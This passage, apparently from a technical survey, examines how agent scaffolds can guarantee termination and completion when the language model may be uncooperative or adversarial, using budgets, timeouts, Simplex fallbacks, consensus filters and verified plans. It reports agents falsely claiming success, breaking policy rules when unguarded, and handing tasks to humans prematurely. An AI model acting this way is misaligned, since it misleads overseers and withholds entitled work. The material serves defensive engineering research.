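Real agents often have nested limits, and the worst case is their product. Suppose a lead agent hands work to 4 sub-agents, each sub-agent takes up to 20 steps, and the scaffold tries the model call in each step up to 3 times. The run can make $4 \times 20 \times 3 = 240$ calls, although no setting is higher than 20. If each call can take two minutes and the calls run one after another, the run can take eight hours.

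When a loop can send work back, the number of attempts left isn't enough to prove termination, because it can go up. Bhardwaj and colleagues arrange workers in a graph, for example a planner followed by a coder and a tester. If the tester runs out of attempts, the scaffold can start a repair round, which reruns the planner and everything after it with fresh attempts.

Their proof tracks a pair of numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left, and compares the repair rounds first. An attempt lowers the number of attempts left. A repair raises that number but lowers the number of repair rounds. Pairs of whole numbers ordered this way can't fall forever, and the run makes at most

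$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

attempts, where $R$ is the number of repair rounds allowed and $m_v$ is the attempt limit of worker $v$. Three workers with five attempts each and two repair rounds can make 45 attempts, a number that the operator can calculate before starting the run.

$R$ has to be one limit for the whole graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each worker has its own repair limit, and a repair also restores the limits of the workers it restarts, two workers can keep a run going forever. For example, the coder's repair restores the tester's limit and the tester's repair restores the coder's, so neither limit runs out.

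The count must also survive a crash, because a counter kept only in memory resets when the program restarts. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead read the number of repair rounds from a log. When they removed this safeguard to check that their tests would detect its absence, the test never ended.

Nested limits don't have to multiply if every part of the system draws on one budget. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), an agent's spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents can't exceed its own budget, and retries count against that budget. A lead agent with 60 calls might keep 12 and give 12 to each of four sub-agents. By induction over the tree of agents, the total stays within 60 however often they retry.

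*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies a similar rule to several resources at once and reports no violations in its delegation experiment. But its monitor checks usage between actions, so one call can exceed the budget before the monitor records what it used, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out. A limit on the number of calls avoids this because the scaffold can count each call before making it. For tokens, the scaffold has to cap the length of each reply in advance.

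### Calls that never return

A round limit can't stop a run if a round never ends, so every call needs its own time limit. When a call reaches its limit, the scaffold can treat it as a failed attempt and continue. If the repair agent allows two minutes for each model call and five for each test run, ten rounds take at most 70 minutes plus the time for the scaffold's own work. The timer has to run outside the process it limits, since a patch with an infinite loop would otherwise hang the timer too.

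Developers can easily overlook time limits for tools because they usually expect tools to finish. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, call this expectation the *return assumption*, that each tool call returns within a bounded time and with its requested action finished. They tested it with 158 command-line invocations that ask a question before acting, such as a request to confirm a deletion, and left the questions unanswered.

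Of the 125 commands that could be tested with a terminal open, 123 hung until the test ended them. Many harnesses, the parts of a scaffold that run commands, avoid this by closing the command's input, so the command has nothing to wait for. With closed input, only 14 of 156 commands hung, but 18 others returned status 0, the code for success, without performing the action. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing.

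Of eight widely used harnesses that Yang and colleagues examined on Linux, three had no time limit for commands. Among the other five, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, Claude Code moves it to the background after 120 seconds, and Codex CLI returns control to the agent after 10 seconds. With Claude Code and Codex CLI, the call has returned, which is enough for a termination proof, but the command may still be running. Gemini CLI's limit is 300 seconds of idleness, which doesn't bound a command that keeps producing output.

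Such waits are uncommon in practice. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls waiting for input in 89,047 public records of agent runs, and in the logs of six professional developers the harness ended 81 of 52,953 shell calls at a time limit. But on their benchmark, where a question must be answered before the action that the task needs can go ahead, tasks run in a plain terminal used 2.9 times as many tokens as the same tasks without the question.

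Their tool, also called RECEIPT, watches the operating system to see whether a command is waiting for input, and tells the agent if it is. It detected 85% of the waits in their test, with no false alarms. Across five models, false claims of success on the benchmark fell from 34 with closed input to 9, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176 out of 225. The tool lets the agent distinguish a slow command from one that will never finish, but it doesn't guarantee completion.

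A time limit also can't show whether an interrupted action took effect. A payment request may go through even though the reply never arrives, so repeating it is risky.

### Loops that no limit covers

Agent frameworks already offer limits on rounds, but developers sometimes omit them or put them in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues call the resulting failure an *infinite agentic loop*, in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly actions, or actions that make the agent's stored state grow, without an effective bound to stop it. A feedback path is any route by which the result of one round leads to another, such as a retry, a tool result returned to the model, or a handoff between agents.

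Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such loops without running the agent. It first translates Python code into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, growing state and limits. This description includes loops that a framework hides, such as one created by a setting that routes every tool result back to the model. IAL-Scan then builds a graph of how these parts connect and searches it for reachable cycles that contain costly actions or growing state.

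For each cycle, IAL-Scan checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the language model's output doesn't count, which matches the assumption that the model may output anything and so may never choose to stop. Finally, a language model filters out likely false alarms.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 public repositories of agent applications. It found 340 candidate loops, and the filter reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six loops did have a working limit, but it was hard to find, such as a framework's default.

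The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which is probably an underestimate. The researchers checked what two simpler methods had flagged and found seven more loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The filter is also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs. But the researchers confirmed each loop by reading code, so the figures don't show how often any of these agents runs without stopping.

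Liu used a different method and found a higher share. Of 835 agent configuration files, 88 had neither a `terminate` tool nor any other stopping mechanism that Liu's checker could recognise. But the checker read only the configuration files, and many projects set such options in code. Liu inspected 50 of the checker's error reports, of all kinds, and 23 were false alarms for this reason.

One of the loops confirmed by Hou and colleagues, in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, can produce the repair agent's simplest blocking run. The code calls the model inside a `while True` loop, which ends if the model requests a tool or returns usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of retries, so a model that keeps returning empty replies keeps the assistant running, and each call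 sends a longer history and costs more.

A limit in the wrong place has the same effect as no limit. In this example, the inner agent has one and the outer loop doesn't:

```
approved, feedback = False, ""
while not approved:
    answer = run_agent(task, feedback, max_turns=10)
    approved, feedback = evaluate(answer)
```

Each call to `run_agent` stops within ten turns. But if `evaluate` is a model or judges a model's answers, it may reject every answer, and each rejection gives the agent ten more turns. Hou and colleagues' tool doesn't accept an inner limit like this as a bound on the outer loop. To bound both loops, the scaffold has to create one counter before the outer loop starts and lower it at every model call, including any that `evaluate` makes.

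## Can the program around the model finish the task when the model does not cooperate?

The scaffold can finish the task if it has its own code for reaching the goal. When the step budget runs out, the scaffold runs that code instead of reporting "gave up". The proof that an arbitrary model can always block completion no longer applies, because it relies on every successful run containing an accepted model output, and the fallback code can succeed without one.

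In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a verified bubble sort, which is simple but slow. A wrapper gives the list to the fast program and starts a timer. The fast program can reach the list only through a verified object that lets it reorder items but not change, add or delete them. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks in a single pass that the items are in order. If the check fails or the timer runs out first, the wrapper uses bubble sort instead.

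Every run therefore ends with a correctly sorted list. Sha notes that this holds for any sorting component, even a person, so it also holds for a language model. The running time is also bounded. If the timer allows one second and bubble sort needs at most ten seconds for a list of that length, the answer arrives within about eleven seconds.

Bubble sort reaches the same goal as the fast program, only later. Few tasks that people give to agents have a fallback that good.

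### The Simplex architecture

Sha's sorting example illustrates the *Simplex architecture*, a pattern for control systems that Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues describe its three parts in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025). The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody can verify it, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The *baseline controller* is simple, and its designers have proved that it meets the specification from any state in a set called the *recoverable region*. The *switching logic* gives control to the baseline controller whenever the system is about to leave that region.

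The switch to the baseline controller has to come early. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, Foo points out that braking just before a car hits a wall is too late to prevent the collision. The recoverable region is therefore smaller than the set of acceptable states. It contains only the states from which the baseline controller can take over, keep the system within its limits and bring it back to its target.

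Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747 stands by. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

Sha lists what engineers must verify in such a system, and the list places no requirements on the complex component itself. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple component or the switching software. The simple component must run in time, and it must work correctly despite those faults.

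Adding more complex components is a poor substitute for a simple one. Foo's slides reproduce Sha's model, in which a program of complexity $C$ built with effort $E$ has reliability $e^{-C/E}$, with the other constants set to 1. With $C=1$ and $E=10$, one program has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split that effort, each version has a reliability of 0.741, and a majority vote among them reaches only 0.833 even if their faults are independent. Sha's model is only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to a scaffold that asks three language models instead of one. The extra models may help on average, but all three can fail.

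### Switching while the fallback can still finish

Engineers mostly use Simplex for safety properties. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that it doesn't suit liveness properties in general because the switching logic looks one period ahead for a violation, and a property with no deadline is never about to be violated.

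The pattern can guarantee completion by a deadline. Phan and colleagues consider a small rover that must visit a list of targets within a fixed time. Its advanced planner may choose any route. Its baseline planner follows a known path from one target to the next, turning on the spot and driving straight at constant speed, so the software can calculate an upper bound on the travel time. The advanced planner stays in control only while the baseline planner could still finish in time from every position the rover might reach before the next check.

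Suppose 20 minutes remain, the next check is in one minute, and the baseline planner would need at most 18 minutes from the worst position the rover could reach by then. The advanced planner can continue, because 19 minutes will be left at the next check. If the baseline planner would instead need 19 minutes or more, it takes over now.

The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the map shows them all, and that the battery lasts. It assumes nothing about the advanced planner, because the rover has a slow route of its own. In the earlier example, the scaffold could not guarantee merging a working patch by the deadline because it had no patch of its own.

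Maderbacher and colleagues automate the construction for properties such as "reach this state within $t$ seconds" and "respond to every event within $t$ seconds". They point out that many papers assume a verified baseline controller, although the guarantee depends on it. Verification also tends to produce a recoverable region that is too small, so the baseline controller takes over more often than necessary. Their system enlarges the region as it runs by proving that the baseline controller can handle states the system previously avoided.

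*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar test to high-level driving commands, checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

A software agent also needs to reserve time for its fallback. Suppose the repair agent must finish within an hour, its fallback takes five minutes, and a round can take seven (two for the model call and five for the tests). The scaffold must not start a round unless at least twelve minutes remain, plus a margin for its own work.

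### Restoring a version or repairing the bug

A simple fallback for the repair agent is to restore an earlier version of the code. The scaffold saves a version that has passed the tests, then runs the `repair` function from the previous section:

```
def repair_or_restore(repo, bug_report, budget, backup):
    status, result = repair(repo, bug_report, budget)
    if status == "gave up":
        restore(repo, backup)          # this version passed the tests earlier
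        return ("restored", backup)
    return (status, result)
```

If `repair` gives up, the scaffold restores a version that passed the tests earlier. So if every call returns, every run ends with the repository at a version that has passed the tests, whatever the model outputs. This is total correctness against an adversarial model, but the goal is weaker than fixing the bug.

Whether the program around the model can fix a bug by restoring an earlier version depends on when the bug appeared. Suppose a change on Tuesday broke a shop's checkout page, and the developers then wrote a test that reproduces the failure. If Monday's version passes the new test and the old ones, restoring it repairs the page but also removes everything else the developers merged on Tuesday. If the bug has been there since the first version, no earlier version passes the new test. The program can still restore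 the last version that passed the old tests, but that version has the same bug.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that the fallback need not come from a trusted source. At each step an unverified controller proposes a sequence of commands, and a decision module checks that the sequence is safe before storing it as the backup plan. If the next proposal fails the check, the system still has the stored one. For some systems the stored plan can be to stop. Similarly, a language model can write the repair agent's backup version, because the scaffold relies only on the test result.

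Sha's requirements also apply here. A patch must not be able to alter the backup or the code that restores it, which is another reason to run the tests in a sandbox. `restore` must also work when the scaffold calls it. Restoring files doesn't recover a deleted database or unsend an email, so an agent that can delete databases or send email may leave the recoverable region in one step. The scaffold has to check such actions before they happen.

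The scaffold can always restore a version it has saved, but no verified program can repair an arbitrary bug. If one could, the model would serve only to save time, as the fast sorter does.

The pattern works best where a reliable conventional method already exists. *GURU* (2026), a multi-agent system for engineering and operations, uses learned agents as the high-performance tier and a rules engine as the decision module. Its fallback tier is conventional software, such as a validated solver or a detect-and-avoid algorithm.

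*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious and treats adapting such methods to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. The cause of a failure matters for diagnosis but less for the guarantee, since a Simplex proof covers every output whatever caused it. The bigger obstacle is the lack of a baseline controller that can do the task.

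### Handing over to a person

Many scaffolds hand the task to a person when the budget runs out, because a person can often repair the bug. Proving completion then requires assuming that the person will respond and succeed, which moves the liveness assumption from the model to the person.

People often don't respond. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by agents on GitHub. In 228 of them (38%), no human reviewer meaningfully engaged, often until the request was closed automatically or after a long period of inactivity. The sample contains only rejected requests, so the share among all agents' pull requests may be quite different.

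*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared kinds of reviewer across 3,109 pull requests. Developers abandoned 21.60% of the requests that only humans reviewed and 34.88% of those that only AI agents reviewed, and the merge rates were 68.37% and 45.20% respectively. Projects may send different kinds of changes to different reviewers, so the gap doesn't show that AI review caused the higher abandonment rate.

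The opposite problem is handing the task to a human too soon. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. In one case it made eleven calls to look up the customer, the order and the products, then transferred the customer when only the exchange remained. An adversarial model could hand over every task, so a scaffold that counts a handover as success guarantees very little.

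A scaffold can use a timer and a fallback when it relies on a person, as Sha's wrapper does with the fast sorter. The repair agent could ask a developer for a patch, wait a day, and restore the backup if no working patch arrives. This again guarantees the weaker goal and gives the developer a chance to reach the stronger one.

### Can a group of models agree?

Another option is to have several models agree on the decision. Computer scientists call this problem *consensus*, and call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously.

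*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests agreement between AI agents with a simple game. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends a number and a justification to all the others, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. A *valid consensus* means that all honest agents hold the same number and that one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

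Of 600 runs without adversaries, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. When the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, though none were, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention them.

Ordinary code solves this version of the game in one round, without any judgement from the models. Every agent receives every starting number, so the scaffold can have each agent adopt the smallest. All the agents then hold the same number, which one of them started with. The runs failed because the scaffold let the models choose the number and decide when to stop.

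Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents in a group with eight honest ones, all running the larger model. Even one made agreement collapse. Most failed runs timed out, and few ended on an invalid result. The voting rule helps explain the timeouts. With four adversaries there are twelve agents, and stopping takes eight votes. If the adversaries never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must, so a single hesitant one can keep the game going.

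These rates are weak evidence about current frontier models, because Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and only one adversarial strategy. But the protocol gives no guarantee for stronger models either, since it doesn't force any agent to move towards the others.

### Filtering what the models read

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried using the scaffold to help agents agree without making the decision for them. The scaffold applies a filter from classical consensus research. When an agent receives the other agents' numbers, ordinary code sorts them and removes the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest. The model receives only the remaining numbers and chooses its next number. With $f=2$, for example, the list 1, 2, 20, 21, 22, 48, 49 becomes 20, 21, 22.

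Their game used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and a growing number of Byzantine agents that pushed towards the extremes. It ran for a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop. Success meant only that all honest agents ended on the same number, which didn't have to be one of the starting numbers.

In classical theory, a suitable algorithm guarantees agreement among $N$ agents, $B$ of them Byzantine, if $N \ge 3B+1$. With 15 honest agents, this allows up to seven adversaries. The unfiltered agents often failed to agree well below that limit. With the filter, they agreed in about 100% of 30 trials at each setting.

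Smaller tests of ten trials each showed the same pattern. At a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls the randomness of the model's replies), two adversaries prevented agreement in every unfiltered trial, while all ten filtered trials succeeded. With four adversaries, the filter raised the number of successes from none to nine. The filter also helped when there were no adversaries, raising agreement from 60% to 100% with $f=6$. Six adversaries prevented agreement among unfiltered agents in every trial, whether it ran for 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, the filter added little, because the unfiltered agents already did well.

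The filter changes only what the model reads, so the model still decides what to output. A model that repeats its first number in every round never moves toward the other agents' numbers, however the scaffold filters its input. The classical theorems avoid this because they prescribe how each agent calculates its next number, for instance as a weighted average of the filtered values. Anand and Pappas left that rule out, so their result is an experimental success rate and not a guarantee. Even thirty successes in thirty trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

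The adversaries were also easy to filter, which may be why the filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that adversaries proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade it.

If the scaffold applied the prescribed rule itself, the theorem would hold, but the models would have no part in the decision. This works for choosing a number between 0 and 50, but not for choosing a repair plan, because nobody has a rule for averaging plans.

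### Checking a plan before the run

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, gives the scaffold more control over the route to the goal. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan as a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls. Conditions on the edges determine which one the agent may take. The graph can't contain cycles, and each path ends in either an *accepting* state, where the task is complete, or a *halting* state, where the agent can't safely proceed.

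The verifier Dafny then checks that every tool call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck between stages, and that every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model has a limited number of attempts to repair the plan.

Some policy rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it:

$$\forall c:\text{write}\;\;\exists c':\text{read}\;\;\; c \prec c' \;\wedge\; \text{path}(c)=\text{path}(c')$$

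The formula requires every write $c$ to be followed by a read $c'$ of the same file ($c \prec c'$). Dafny tracks the calls along each path and checks the formula at every final state, whether accepting or halting. It rejects a plan that goes straight from writing to "done", and accepts the plan once the model adds a read in between.

During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can then consult the plan to find an alternative. The monitor can't make the agent perform a later read, so Soteria checks for missing follow-up actions when the task is complete.

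He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. These came from simulated airline and retail customer service and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Soteria's agents broke no rules, while no other method managed this in any setting. The table shows Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested:

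| Tasks | Success with Soteria | Best success with another method | Violations with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 88.0% | 56.0% | 11 |
| Retail (114) | 90.4% | 46.5% | 17 |
| Toolathlon (43) | 18.6% | 11.6% | 34 |

The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so the count of zero is less surprising. They also corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

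The gain in success is less certain for weaker models. In five repeats of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts to repair each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Verifying the plans also accounted for only a small part of the gain. With the same model and the full number of attempts, verification raised success from 44% to 46%, adding reusable sub-plans raised it to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%.

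With Soteria, even the best model, Opus, completed only 18.6% of the Toolathlon tasks. Without safeguards it completed 30.2%, though it broke rules in most of those runs.

Verifying a plan proves that any run that follows it to a final state contains the required follow-up actions, provided the descriptions of what the tools do are accurate. It doesn't prove that a run will reach a final state. "The plan can't get stuck" means that a permitted next step always exists, but the model still has to take it. By default, the model can also depart from the plan as long as the monitor finds no violation.

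Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, but the model can still propose a forbidden call over and over, or reply without calling any tool. The system then returns an error or prompts the model to continue. In the experiments, a limit of 100 steps ended such runs, and a run could reach that limit after writing a file but before the required read. The policy check also accepts a plan that halts immediately, because the policy requires a read only after a write.

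For this rule, the scaffold could read the file back itself, without waiting for the model to request it, because it already has the name of the file the model just wrote. As long as these reads succeed, every write gets its follow-up, even if the model never replies again. This fallback works for any follow-up whose content the scaffold already has, but checking whether the file contains the right answer may still require the model.

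## What does it mean to assume that the model is fair?

A fallback in ordinary code can restore an old version of the repository, but it usually can't write the missing patch. To prove that the repair agent eventually merges a working patch, we have to assume something about the model, for example that it doesn't fail forever. This *fairness assumption* excludes certain infinite runs, such as the run in which every reply is an apology, so the proof covers only the remaining runs.

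Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe the result as a guarantee that the good thing happens as long as the system behaves fairly, with no guarantee otherwise.

### Weak and strong fairness

Fairness assumptions come from the study of concurrent programs, in which several processes take turns. One of van Glabbeek and Höfner's examples has two processes:

```
y = 1
process 1:   y = 0
process 2:   while y > 0: y = y + 1
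```

We treat each round of process 2 as a single step. The program finishes soon after process 1 acts, but process 2 might take every turn, and then `y` grows forever. The progress assumption doesn't exclude this run, because the program never stalls.

To exclude it, choose a set of steps $T$, which van Glabbeek and Höfner call a *task*. A task is possible in a state if the program could take one of its steps next. The two standard assumptions differ in how often the task has to be possible:

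- *Weak fairness*: if $T$ stays possible from some point on, the program does $T$ infinitely often.

$$\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}\,\text{possible}(T) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{done}(T)$$

- *Strong fairness*: if $T$ is possible infinitely often, the program does $T$ infinitely often.

$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{possible}(T) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{done}(T)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point from now on" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on". $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}$ means "always, from some point on", and $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}$ means "infinitely often". In the example, `y = 0` stays possible as long as process 1 hasn't acted, so weak fairness is enough to exclude the run in which process 1 never acts.

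Now suppose two agents share a lock on a repository, and each is meant to repeatedly take the lock, make a change and release it. While one agent holds the lock, the other can't take it. A run in which the first agent gets the lock every time is weakly fair, because the second agent's chance to take it never lasts. The run isn't strongly fair, because the second agent could take the lock each time the first releases it, but never does.

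For the repair agent, let $T$ be "the model returns a patch that passes the tests". $T$ is possible while the scaffold waits for a reply, but not while the tests run, so we need strong fairness. If we described a whole round as one step, $T$ would be possible in every state and weak fairness would be enough. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that a proof that relies on weak fairness can fail once someone describes the same system in smaller steps.

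Strong fairness is harder to implement than weak fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner imagine a clerk who serves three windows in turn. If the only customer at window 3 always arrives just after the clerk starts at window 1 and leaves just before the clerk finishes at window 2, the clerk never serves that customer, even though the customer is waiting there infinitely often. They cite a proof that a strongly fair scheduler for $n$ windows needs at least $n!$ memory states, whereas a weakly fair one needs only $n$. For ten windows, a strongly fair scheduler therefore needs at least 3,628,800 states, and a weakly fair one needs 10.

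### Fair turns and good answers

A fairness assumption excludes different runs depending on which sets of steps count as tasks. Van Glabbeek and Höfner classify twelve notions of fairness from the literature by this choice and by whether the fairness is weak or strong. If each process is a task, fairness means only that every process keeps getting turns, whereas if each instruction is a task, fairness also affects what a process does with its turn.

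One of their examples is a single process that can either do $a$ and start again, or do $b$ and stop. If it does $a$ forever, the run is fair to the process, which gets every turn, but unfair to the instruction $b$, which is always possible but never happens.

Likewise, a language model inside an agent can return an empty string on every turn if we assume only that it keeps getting turns. That assumption is fairness about *scheduling*, and it doesn't help the repair agent, whose loop already calls the model in every round. To exclude the blocking run, we need fairness about *outcomes*, which means that a model that is asked again and again eventually gives an acceptable answer.

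Programmers can make scheduling fair, for example by keeping waiting processes in a queue, but outcome fairness is always an assumption about the model, because no scaffold can make the model's answers fair.

The word "fairness" can hide this difference. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 properties that a system of agents should have, 16 for the agent that coordinates the work and 14 for the life of a single sub-task. Two of the 30 carry the label "fairness". One concerns calls to other agents, and it reads

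$$AG(\text{A2A\_Call} \rightarrow AF(\text{A2A\_Response}))$$

$AG$ means "at every point of every run" and $AF$ means "eventually, however the run continues". The other property is the same requirement for tool calls. An error or a timeout counts as a response, so a scaffold can satisfy both properties by putting a time limit on every call.

The same list puts the demands on the model's answers under "liveness". For example, the model must eventually build a plan of sub-tasks once the user's intent is clear. A model that returns only malformed plans violates this property while satisfying both fairness properties. Another liveness property requires every sub-task to end as completed, failed with an error, or cancelled. This resembles the guarantee of "done" or "gave up", and it also needs a retry limit, because the life cycle defined for sub-tasks allows them to fail, wait for a retry and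 start again. Allegrini and colleagues define these properties but leave checking them against real code to future work.

### Is it reasonable to assume fairness?

Van Glabbeek and Höfner think that people assume fairness far too readily. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can answer at any time or do something else, such as eat an apple. If answering counts as a task of its own, every notion of fairness they discuss, weak or strong, implies that Alice eventually answers. But Alice may have broken up with Bob and never want to speak to him again. They write that "there is nothing in our understanding of the physical universe that supports" the belief that anyone who tries often enough will succeed.

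They propose a weaker assumption called *justness*. Once a step is possible, at least one of the components it needs must eventually take part in some step. Suppose Cateline wants to eat a croissant in Paris while Alice and Bob make endless phone calls in London. The progress assumption allows a run that consists only of phone calls, since the system as a whole keeps moving. Justness excludes it, because nothing in London involves Cateline. Similarly, an agent working on one repository can't hold up an unrelated agent forever. But justness doesn't guarantee that Alice will answer the phone, since she takes part in other steps, or that a model will write a working patch.

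They do accept fairness in some cases. Their main example is the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel and resends any that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. No such protocol works if the channel loses every message, so without a fairness assumption we would have to reject them all, and we couldn't tell a good protocol from one with a mistake in its logic.

One reply to the warning is that if success has the same non-zero chance on every attempt, then repeated attempts succeed with probability one. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, answers that the chance may shrink with each attempt, fast enough that success is never certain. He adds that people often include an outcome in their description of a system without knowing whether it can happen. He attributes an unexplained choice to some part of the environment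 that we don't understand, and so treats it as demonic.

Fairness is easier to justify for a language model than for Alice. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every string some probability, including every working patch. But many deployments cut off unlikely tokens, which gives some strings zero probability, and a scaffold has no way to check whether the working patches are among them.

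### Plans that retry

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that choose sequences of actions, have studied this question for decades. An action such as "remove block A from the table" may succeed or leave the block where it was. A *strong plan* reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. In the repair agent's terms, a scaffold is a strong plan if it starts in $F$, the set from which every run reaches the goal. A *strong cyclic plan* may repeat actions, and reaches the goal provided that they don't keep failing forever. "Keep trying to remove the block" is strong cyclic but not strong, because every attempt could fail.

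There are two ways to make "bad luck doesn't last forever" precise, and Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare them. *State-action fairness* is a condition on individual runs. If the plan takes action $a$ in state $s$ infinitely often, then each possible outcome $s'$ follows infinitely often:

$$\bigwedge_{(s,a,s')} \Big(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}(s \wedge a) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}(s \wedge a \wedge \mathbf{X}\,s')\Big)$$

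The large $\wedge$ means this holds for every possible transition, and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next state". *Stochastic fairness* instead treats outcomes as random draws. Each possible outcome has an unknown non-zero probability that depends only on the state and the action, and the plan must reach the goal with probability one.

When the goal is to eventually reach one of a given set of states, the two notions are equivalent. Aminof and colleagues repeat the proof, which assumes that both the system and the plan's memory are finite.

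First, suppose the plan reaches the goal on every state-action fair run. If the plan takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability one, each outcome that has a fixed non-zero probability follows infinitely often. So with probability one, a random run is state-action fair and therefore reaches the goal.

For the converse, suppose the plan reaches the goal with probability one, but some state-action fair run misses it. By fairness, the run visits every possible successor of the states it visits infinitely often infinitely often too, so no possible step leads out of this set of states. The set contains no goal state, because the run never reaches the goal. The run entered the set after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a non-zero probability. A random run therefore has a non-zero chance of entering the set before reaching the goal and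 then never leaving, which contradicts the assumption that the plan reaches the goal with probability one.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove a related result for finite systems. Strong fairness towards every individual transition guarantees that the goal is reached if and only if the goal is still reachable from every state the system can get into. Suppose the repair agent starts each round from the same prompt and some reply the model can give contains a working patch. Then a merge is always reachable, unless the model can also do something irreversible. If a patch can delete the only copy of the repository, the agent can reach a state from which no merge is possible, and no fairness assumption of this kind can guarantee a merge.

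### Two accepted replies in a row

The two notions give different results for more complicated goals. Aminof and colleagues use an example with three states, $l$, $m$ and $r$, and only one action. From $l$ or $r$, the action always leads to $m$. From $m$, it leads to $l$ or $r$. The system starts in $l$, and the goal is to be in $l$ at some point and again two steps later.

We can think of $m$ as a call to a model, $l$ as an accepted reply and $r$ as a rejected one. The goal is then two accepted replies in a row. Consider a run that alternates between them:

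$$l\; m\; r\; m\; l\; m\; r\; m\; \dots$$

The action taken in $m$ leads to each of $l$ and $r$ infinitely often, so the run is state-action fair. But the run never returns to $l$ two steps after visiting it, and no plan can do better, because there is only one action. Under stochastic fairness, the system meets the goal with probability one, because after each visit to $l$, the next call has the same non-zero chance of leading back to $l$.

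This difference caused mistakes in the planning literature. Aminof and colleagues identify three published papers whose algorithms were meant for state-action fairness but are correct only for stochastic fairness. The algorithms extend the state with a memory that tracks progress towards the goal, then look for a plan in the enlarged system.

In the example, such a memory might record whether the previous reply was accepted. This splits $m$ into two states, "$m$ after an accepted reply" and "$m$ after a rejected reply". In the alternating run, the first state always leads to $r$, although $l$ is also possible. The run is now unfair, so the assumption excludes it, and a plan that didn't work before appears to work, even though only the scaffold's notes have changed and the model behaves as before. Stochastic fairness doesn't have this problem, because adding such a memory doesn't change the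 probabilities.

### A conversation that never repeats

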